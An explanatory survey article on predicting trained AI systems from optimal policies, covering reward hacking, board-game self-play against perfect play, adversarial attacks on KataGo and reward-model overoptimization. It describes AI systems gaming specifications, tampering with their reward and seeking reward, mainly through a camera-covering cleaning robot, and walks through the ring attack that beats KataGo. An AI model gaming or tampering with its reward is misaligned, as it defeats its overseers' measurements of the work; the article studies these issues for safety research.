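# The track record of predicting trained AI systems from optimal policies

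## What does it mean to predict a trained system from an optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring process gives the outcome a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make behavior that led to high scores more frequent. Engineers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chat assistants this way.

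Training pushes a system toward high scores, so one shortcut for predicting its behavior is to work out what a system with the highest possible score would do and expect the real one to act similarly. A forecast of this kind is a *limit prediction*, because it describes the limit that training would reach if nothing held it back. Researchers have made limit predictions about play in board games, cheating on tests and the pursuit of power, among other things, and many of these can now be checked against trained systems.

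### Rewards, returns and optimal policies

The usual account divides time into steps. At each step the system faces a situation, called its *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network and often assigns probabilities to several actions instead of picking one.

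An action that pays well now may forfeit more later, so the quantity of interest is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, writes the return from step t onward as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps contributes 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Both the environment and the policy can behave randomly, so researchers compare policies by *expected* return, the average over everything that could happen. An *optimal policy*, written π*, has the highest expected return of all possible policies:

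π* = argmax over π of E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where E averages over starting states and chance events when the policy π chooses the actions. This definition ranks policies only by what they earn. It leaves open how a policy arrives at its actions, and quite different policies can tie for first place. It also leaves behavior undetermined in situations that never arise from the starting states, because what a policy does there adds nothing to the average.

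Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office robot that earns reward for seeing no messes, and pointed out that it might simply close its eyes. Suppose the robot works ten-minute shifts and earns 1 point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. Cleaning the room takes two minutes, after which the picture stays clean, so cleaning earns 8 points. Covering the camera at the start of the shift earns 10. If these are the only two options and the discount factor γ is 1, a policy that covers the camera with probability p has an expected return of 8(1 − p) + 10p = 8 + 2p. This is largest at p = 1, so the optimal policy always covers the camera. The same policy would be optimal with a lower discount factor, because covering the camera also earns reward sooner.

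### The inference in three steps

A limit prediction goes like this:

1. Write down the training objective as the training process computes it, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. For the robot that is minutes without visible dirt, not minutes with a clean floor.
2. Ask what a perfect maximizer of that objective would do. It would cover the camera.
3. Expect the trained network to do likewise.

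Ordinary engineering uses the same reasoning as people who worry about AI. The survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that a designer has to define the decision problem so that an optimal policy performs the task the designer wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) even bases an optimistic argument on this reasoning. It proposes learning the reward function from a user's feedback, and argues that a suitable reward function exists. The argument starts from the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If that set is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history lies in the set, and any optimal policy will then stay inside it. The paper adds that a learned reward model may fail to capture such a function, and that the trained agent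 may not come close enough to the intended behavior. Both this hopeful argument and the camera story depend on trained networks resembling optimal policies, so evidence that they don't would weaken both.

Working out what a perfect maximizer would do is harder than it looks in the robot example. Murphy calls computing the optimal policy "wildly intractable" when the system sees only part of its surroundings, as any robot with a camera does. Analysts therefore rarely compute it, and instead find a strategy that outscores the intended one and predict that the optimal policy will use it. Covering the camera does outscore cleaning, but this shows only that cleaning is not optimal. If the robot could also write 1,000 into the memory cell that stores its score, the optimal policy would do that and might leave the camera alone. The pessimistic conclusion that the optimal policy won't clean would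 still hold, but the prediction that it will cover the camera could be wrong. A limit prediction therefore depends on how completely its author has listed the available actions.

Amodei and colleagues describe wrong objectives as leading to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", which captures the appeal of this reasoning well. They distinguish this problem from accidents caused by too little data or supervision. More data and better algorithms can fix those accidents, but a robot with the wrong objective only gets better at maximizing it as it learns. The argument seems right about the limit, but how close real training comes to that limit is an empirical question.

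### When does training reach the optimum?

Some algorithms have been proved to reach an optimal policy under certain conditions. The classic case is Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action it took partway toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. In the computer scientist Mark Humphrys's summary, Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these entries converge to values that define an optimal policy if they are stored in a lookup table, training tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) shrinks on a suitable schedule. The rates must add up to infinity, so that they can undo any initial error,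 but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Large networks do not meet these conditions. A language model has no table with an entry for every possible text. It generalizes, so an adjustment for one situation changes its behavior in others, and Murphy discusses a combination of ingredients, the "deadly triad", that can make value estimates unstable once a network replaces the table. Realistic training runs also don't try every action in every state even once.

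The prediction could still be right without the guarantee, because a network might get near the optimum anyway, or near enough in the respect the prediction concerns. Whether it does depends largely on *exploration*, the trying of different actions during training, because training cannot reinforce a strategy that the system never tries.

Suppose the cleaning robot accidentally covers its camera in one shift out of a thousand. The chance that this never happens in 500 training shifts is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Over 5,000 shifts, it is below 1 percent. When the accident does happen, the robot earns 10 for the shift, compared with an average of around 8. An algorithm that strengthens above-average behavior then makes the robot more likely to cover its camera again. More such shifts follow and strengthen the behavior further, so a rare accident can become a habit.

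But the accident rate might not stay at one in a thousand. A robot that starts out wandering at random will probably learn to clean first, because cleaning earns more points than wandering and is easy to discover by chance. As the robot cleans more, it does everything else less often, including touching the lens. If the accident rate drops to zero before the first accident happens, the robot will stay at 8 points a shift however long training continues.

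Leike and colleagues called the general problem the "reward-result gap", meaning the difference between the reward supplied in training and the reward the trained agent appears to be optimizing. They listed many causes, including infrequent rewards, bad training settings, and too little exploration. They noted that even agents that are provably optimal given their initial beliefs may explore too little to converge to the optimal policy.

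### Endpoint, directional and specific claims

People who reason from optimal policies make claims of different strengths. An *endpoint* claim is that a system will do X with enough optimization. A *directional* claim is that more optimization brings more X, where more optimization could mean longer training, a larger network or a wider search over possible answers. A *specific* claim is that a particular system, as trained, will do X.

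The endpoint claim about the cleaning robot is arithmetic, since 10 is more than 8. It would remain true even if no robot ever built touched its own lens, and its defender could always reply that the robots had not been optimized enough. This makes endpoint claims hard to refute, a problem covered in a section near the end.

The directional claim is riskier than the endpoint claim and does not follow from it. The robot that learns to clean first covers the camera less often as training proceeds, at least for a while and perhaps for good. Anyone can check a directional claim by measuring the behavior at several points during training, or in several systems of different ability. To make a specific claim, a forecaster needs facts that the objective does not contain, such as how the robot behaved at first, what it happened to try, and when the engineers stopped training it.

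One work can contain claims of different strengths. The remark by Amodei and colleagues about perfect learning and infinite data concerns an endpoint. They also made a directional claim, which later systems could have contradicted, that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They were more guarded about particular systems, writing that the robot "might" close its eyes and that these problems "may not occur" in the relatively simple systems of 2016. A claim that something "might" happen is a useful warning, but no observation of a single robot could prove it wrong, so it deserves little credit as a forecast when some robot does misbehave. The evidence sections that follow judge each prediction by which of its endpoint, directional and specific claims held.

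### Specification gaming, reward tampering and reward-seeking

The robot could collect 10 points in several ways while the floor is still dirty. It could drop an opaque sheet over the dirt as soon as the shift begins. The camera would still work and its picture would be accurate, but no dirt would be visible. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well through an unintended solution without altering the scoring process. If the robot overwrote its stored score, that would be *reward tampering*, or raising the score by altering the process that computes or records it.

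The covered camera is a borderline case. The robot has changed neither the scoring code nor the stored number, but it has cut off the information the code relies on. Leike and colleagues list interfering with the observation the reward is based on as a method of tampering, and on that reading covering the lens is tampering.

Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and tampering. Their examples include a robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies and pours bleach down the drain, and a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Leike and colleagues kept the term but separated the two kinds of behavior, partly because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward function would stop the robot from pouring bleach, but preventing tampering may instead require engineers to secure the software and hardware that produce the reward.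 The distinction also matters for the track record, because even many cases of specification gaming would be little evidence about whether trained systems tamper. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived".

Some unexpected routes to a high score are welcome. Leike and colleagues contrast exploited bugs with move 37 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor and delighted the program's designers. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended, and only sometimes on whether they expected it.

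A system is *reward-seeking* if its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the *grader* rewards, whatever its motive. The grader is the process that scores its output, such as a test suite, a person, or a learned reward model. Suppose two cleaning robots are scored through their cameras, and both cover the lens. The engineers then move the scoring to a dust sensor in the floor and tell both robots. One keeps covering its lens because training strengthened that habit. The other uncovers its lens and tries to get a good reading from the dust sensor. Only the second robot is reward-seeking, and it may well start cleaning honestly if a clean floor is the easiest way to score well on the new sensor.

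Until the engineers changed the scoring, both robots followed an optimal policy and earned 10 points a shift, so optimality alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Predicting that training will produce reward-seekers also requires a claim about how training shapes a network. Critics have argued since 2022 that reward strengthens certain behavior without thereby becoming the trained system's goal.

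## How close does self-play training come to perfect play in board games?

Predictions from optimal policies are easiest to check in board games. The rules fix the score, so the reward in training is exactly what the designers want. For some games, computers have also worked out the best move in every position, so researchers can compare a trained program with an optimal policy move by move.

### What perfect play means

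In chess, Go and Connect Four both players see the whole position, and whatever one player wins the other loses. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Each position s then has a value v(s) for the player whose turn it is, which follows from the values of the positions one move later:

v(s) = max over moves a of −v(position after a)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The rules give the values of finished games, so a computer can start from those and work backwards. A *minimax-optimal* policy always chooses a move that reaches the maximum, so it never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. It also guarantees at least the value of the starting position against every possible opponent, so nobody can exploit it. These two properties need separate tests, because a program could play almost flawlessly against ordinary opponents and still lose badly to an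 unusual one.

In self-play training, a program plays both sides and learns from the results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 1951 and 2015 showing that idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. When one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit equilibrium play. These results are a reason to expect self-play to approach perfect play, but they assume unlimited training. Whether an actual program is superhuman, whether it is nearly perfect on typical positions, and whether it is perfect everywhere are separate questions with different answers.

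### The AlphaZero training loop

Most of the programs discussed below descend from AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle that goes like this:

1. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result.
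2. A tree search tries out continuations from the position. It favors moves that have a high p, that have led to good estimates so far, or that have had few tries. The share of tries that each move receives forms a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks its move using π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games.

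The quantity that training minimizes in the last step is

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. The second falls as the network gives more probability to the moves the search ranked highest, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.

The cycle improves play because the search looks ahead, which the network alone does not do. If the search's π is a little better than the network's p, training the network to imitate π improves it, and the next search starts from the improved network. But the program learns only from its own searches and games. When a player makes an error and the opponent fails to punish it, the error goes into the training data as good play.

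In 2017, AlphaZero, which was trained by self-play, beat the best programs of the day at chess, shogi and Go. The chess version overtook Stockfish, a champion program with handcrafted rules for judging positions, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialized processors generated the games. In matches of 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

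Chess programs had already surpassed the human world champion in 1997, so the word "superhuman" is justified. The Go match also shows that AlphaZero was some way from perfect. The match had no draws, so with perfect play the same color would win every game. AlphaZero lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black, so whichever color wins with perfect play, AlphaZero lost at least 19 of its 50 games with that color.

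### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tables

Nobody has solved chess, but tables of perfect play exist for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (*On the Road to Perfection?*, 2022) used such tables to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero. By 2020 Leela had passed AlphaZero's published strength.

The two checkpoints tested came from one training run. The weak one was 60 updates on from random play, and the strong one was the best of the run up to May 2021. Each checkpoint chose a move in every position from nine types of three- and four-piece ending, except positions where all moves lead to the same result. It did this with the network alone and again with 400 steps of search. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the outcome, so a slow win counted the same as a fast one. The table gives the number of mistakes for five of the endings,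 and the last row gives the total for all nine.

| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
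| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All nine endings | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

Without search, the weak, barely trained network makes mistakes in about 10 percent of positions and the strong, fully trained one in 0.23 percent. With search, the strong network makes a mistake in about one position in 29,000, and none in three-piece endings. These results strongly support the directional claim, since both more training and more search bring the program closer to optimal play. Each can partly replace the other. In queen against rook, the weak network with 400 search steps makes slightly fewer mistakes than the strong network without search.

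In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, search corrected the network's preference for the wrong move. One queen move wins and another only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability (10.7 percent against 9.7), but it estimated a much better result after the winning move (0.35 against 0.01), so a few search steps were enough to switch to the winning move. Search takes longer when the probabilities and the estimated results both favor the wrong move. In one such position, it needed about 12,000 steps to settle on a winning move.

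The remaining mistakes are more frequent in unusual positions. In queen against rook, the side to move can usually force a win, and only 3.4 percent of positions are draws. The strong network on its own errs in about 2 percent of those draws and 0.15 percent of the wins. When the researchers sorted positions by the number of moves to a decisive result, the distances with the fewest positions had the highest error rates. They had not counted how often such positions came up in training, but too little training on them seems the natural explanation.

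Three- and four-piece endings are also the simplest part of chess. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller then compared Leela with a newer Stockfish that includes a small neural network, using a sample of five-piece endings. They set both programs to the same playing strength, below the best of either. With bishop and knight against a lone pawn, Leela's network alone erred in 3.4 percent of won positions and 3.6 percent of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 4.3 and 7.5 percent. With queen and rook against a pawn, 87 percent of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where it was attacking the pawn, which human players seldom fail to capture. Adding 400 steps of search eliminated most of the mistakes in the four endings where they tried it.

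### Where more search stops helping

The same group at the University of Alberta then tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program and another descendant of AlphaZero. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) checks its moves against an exact solver, which can handle endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate small battles. On 22 hard textbook puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58 percent of the time, and 74 percent with 100 search steps. On 126 positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly, it found one 94 percent of the time, and 98 percent with the same search. Many of these positions have between four and ten winning moves, which makes a correct move easier to find.

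Small error rates add up over a game. If a program has a 98 percent chance of keeping a win at each critical move, and errors are independent, it will keep the win through six such moves only about 89 percent of the time. When KataGo played the solver from the 126 positions, with 500 search steps per move, it won 90.8 percent of the games it started from a winning position.

On these Go puzzles, more search did not consistently bring play closer to perfect. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 steps to 102,400, and the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo ended up spending nearly all its search on a losing one. How much search helps depends on the quality of the network's estimates, which in these positions barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones.

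So "nearly perfect on typical positions" fairly describes Leela in simple endings and KataGo in forgiving ones, but it doesn't apply to puzzles chosen for their difficulty. We don't know whether it applies to the middle of a chess game, because no tables of perfect play cover those positions.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found play that was much further from perfect. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games that have exact solvers. One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to line up four. Over 60 games of self-play, 78.5 percent of the program's moves matched the solver's, and every game contained at least one error. On 56 randomly generated positions, the match rate was 59 percent.

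These percentages are not directly comparable with the chess figures, because the Connect Four solver gives higher scores to faster wins and slower losses. A move that delays a win or hastens a loss therefore counts as an error in Connect Four, but not in the chess study.

Kong and colleagues print one complete game with the solver's score for each move, so its errors can be recounted by the chess standard. The program departed from the solver's choice in 8 of 39 moves. Three of those moves only changed how soon the game would end. The other five changed the outcome, for example from a win to a draw, so the error rate in this game is 13 percent by the chess standard instead of 21 percent. One game is weak evidence about the average, but the stricter count seems to explain only part of the gap. On average, the program made its first error within the first two moves of the game. The first player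 can win Connect Four, but only by the smallest margin that the solver records, so any wrong first move gives up the win.

Training was also very short. The program played 20 rounds of 700 games, or 14,000 games in all, which is roughly half a million positions if those games were as long as the average test game. Each AlphaZero run in 2017 took 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions per step, or 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. Chess is a far larger game than Connect Four, so this comparison doesn't show how much training Connect Four needs. But the experiment was a small run, and it doesn't establish the limit of self-play in Connect Four. Kong and colleagues evaluated only the final checkpoint of each run and left the effect of larger search budgets and other networks to later work.

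Chomp gives a cleaner measurement because every winning move counts as correct, fast or slow, and only positions with a winning move are scored. Players take turns picking a square from a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. The program found a winning move in 47.4 percent of the scored positions on a 10×11 board and 60.9 percent on a 9×10 board.

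The same method did well on square boards. In the games printed for 9×9 and 10×10, the program played every winning turn correctly. It found the simple winning strategy for square boards, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copy the opponent's moves on the other arm. Adding a column breaks the symmetry, and on 10×11 only one of the 110 possible first moves wins.

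A second set of programs was also trained on the solver's answers, with the network, search and number of games unchanged. On the 10×11 board, these programs played all 60 test games without an error. This suggests that the plain program's errors came at least partly from what self-play taught it, and not only from limits on what its network could represent. The game records contain direct evidence of bad lessons. In Connect Four, 14 percent of the positions that were lost according to the solver ended in a win for the losing side because the opponent missed the chance, and these games teach the network that a lost position is good.

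Even the programs that played 10×11 Chomp flawlessly from the start found a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play training rewards champions because the program only has to win the games it plays.

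### Why Nim is hard

Chomp is an *impartial* game, which means both players have the same moves available. In Nim, the simplest impartial game, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

When every heap has a single counter, each turn removes one heap, and the player to move wins exactly when the number of heaps is odd. Someone who can see all the heaps but one, and doesn't know whether that one is still there, can't tell who is winning. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a decent idea of who is ahead. Neural networks learn well when parts of the input help predict the answer, but they don't help predict *parity* (whether a number is odd or even) if any part is missing.

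With larger heaps, players can find the winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary. A position is lost for the player to move if every binary column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the two fives cancel each other, and the heaps of 1 (binary 01) and 3 (binary 11) together leave a single one in the twos column. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2 (binary 10).

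Zhou and Riis gave this position to an AlphaZero-style program that they had trained on five-heap Nim. Its network put 97.4 percent of the probability on taking eight counters, which loses. Search did not find the winning move, which received one try out of 65,536 and about nine out of more than four million, even though the network's other output rated the position after the favored move as almost certainly lost.

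Performance fell quickly as the researchers added heaps. The network correctly identified the winning side about 90 percent of the time with five heaps, just over 60 percent with six, and no more often than chance with seven. Size alone can't explain this, because seven-heap Nim has 645,120 positions, fewer than half as many as the queen-against-rook ending that Leela plays almost perfectly.

Two control experiments support the parity explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table for five-heap Nim and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's move accuracy reached about 80 percent, roughly twice the network's. This fits the convergence proof for Q-learning, which also requires a table. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. Under these rules parity no longer matters, and the best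 plan is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

The network was small, though, and the program used only 50 to 100 search steps per move in training. Zhou and Riis say they are not trying to prove that such programs can never master Nim, and they suggest that a network built to ignore the order of the heaps might do better. The improvement that Chomp programs got from the solver's answers also suggests that the network isn't the only weakness. Even so, a person with a pencil can play Nim perfectly after a few minutes of instruction, so the seven-heap program's results are a good reason not to assume that an easy optimal policy will be easy to learn.

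### Can an opponent exploit a superhuman program?

All the tests so far measure how often a program errs in a set of positions. A minimax-optimal policy must also be safe against an opponent that looks for its errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo by training *adversarial policies*, programs whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent.

KataGo had to have weak spots, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. But it was reasonable to expect them to be hard to find, because self-play should already have discovered the easy exploits and training would then have removed them. A theoretical paper from 2020 had also argued that games like Go become more *transitive* as skill rises, meaning that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

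The adversary used a modified AlphaZero loop. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network during its own search, and learned only from its own moves. Training it took 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. Its win rate depended on how much KataGo searched:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
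| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and with 10 million, a single move can take over an hour on good home hardware. More search makes KataGo safer, but few users could supply the computing time it needs.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The trick doesn't require a computer's precision, since one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won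 after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The defense worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 search steps. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same version using 4,096 steps.

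*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks and defenses. A new adversary won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps, although that version had received more than twice as much training on such attacks as an earlier version. The researchers also trained their own defender by alternating attack and defense for nine rounds, and the final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, then won 81 percent of games against it at 512 search steps. A Go program they built around a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, was also vulnerable to ring attacks. To a human, the successive attacks look like small variations on one idea, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them.

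With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. This is plausible because positions that never arise don't affect expected return. If a program playing copies of itself never meets such a ring, training provides no signal to correct its misjudgment of rings. The convergence results assume an idealized process that leaves no such gaps. This is the same exploration problem the cleaning robot had, except that here the untried behavior is the opponent's.

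The strongest open Go program is therefore not "perfect everywhere", and the flaw matters in practice because an amateur strategy can expose it. This does not refute the endpoint claim. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the defended versions needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate, and they think much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. But someone relying on the endpoint claim in 2022 would have wrongly expected a program this far above human level to be safe against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

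## Does optimizing a learned reward model end by making results worse?

Unlike a board game's score, the helpfulness of an answer to an arbitrary question cannot be written down as an exact reward. Companies that train chat assistants therefore use a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from human judgments to score answers. Its score is a *proxy reward* because it only approximates what people want. The limit prediction is that training against a proxy will eventually make answers worse while the proxy reward keeps rising, a stage that researchers call *reward overoptimization*. This prediction reflects an older idea, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

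### Why a perfect maximizer finds the errors

An output's proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the output's true quality and X is the proxy's error. A perfect maximizer picks the output with the largest U. A point of error adds as much to U as a point of quality, so if errors vary widely among outputs, the maximizer will probably pick one that the proxy badly overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example in which a language model can answer a prompt in three ways, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two answers 49 percent of the time and the worst one 2 percent of the time. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature. If the irrelevant scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.44 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly,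 so it would look good in a test on typical outputs, but a perfect maximizer of the proxy always gives the worst answer.

Knowing that a reward model is imperfect isn't enough to predict that optimizing it will end by making results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy adding the same constant to every true score is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly. It also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true reward can rise throughout optimization, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

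Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem with stronger premises. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world. Their utility is continuous and increases with each attribute, but limited resources mean that more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy that also increases continuously with its attributes but includes only some of the L. The robot drives this proxy toward the highest value it can reach, or upward forever if there is no highest value. Then for any level of utility u, however low, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

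1. For every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. How low depends on u.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least u, which exists because the set of those states is compact. The robot can reduce an attribute the proxy omits a little further and use the freed resources to increase one it includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually bring utility below u.

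Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly toward those two, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy reaches its maximum at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, less than at the start.

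This claim is about the endpoint of optimization, and it holds for any method that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum. But a learned reward model may not fit the premises. It takes the whole answer as input, so it may weight everything slightly wrongly rather than leave something out.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Engineers train the reward model to predict these choices, usually with a formula that gives the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b as

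P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the reward model's score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Engineers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π₀(y))

which sums over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the new policy π often gives answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Training then maximizes

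E[U] − λ·KL(π‖π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe its main purpose as keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where its errors should be small.

With the penalty, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/λ), so an output's probability rises with both its score and its probability at the start. The table applies this formula to the three-answer example.

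| Penalty λ | KL in nats | Share of worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With a strong penalty, the policy mainly shifts from the second-best answer to the best one, which improves quality. Once the policy has stopped giving the second-best answer, it can raise the proxy further only by giving the worst answer more often. The perfect maximizer in the last row is worse than the untrained model, but the policy in the second row is better than both.

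### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To observe overoptimization in a real language model, one has to measure true quality at many points, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the "gold" standard. By definition, its score was the true reward.
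2. A language model produced pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized answers against a proxy and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They optimized either by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the original ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

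The average gold reward first rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. α describes the initial rise and β describes the bend downward. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

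In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. They predicted this result in advance, but they did so by extending a measured curve rather than by reasoning about what a perfect maximizer would do.

### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

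d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β·exp(α/β − 1).

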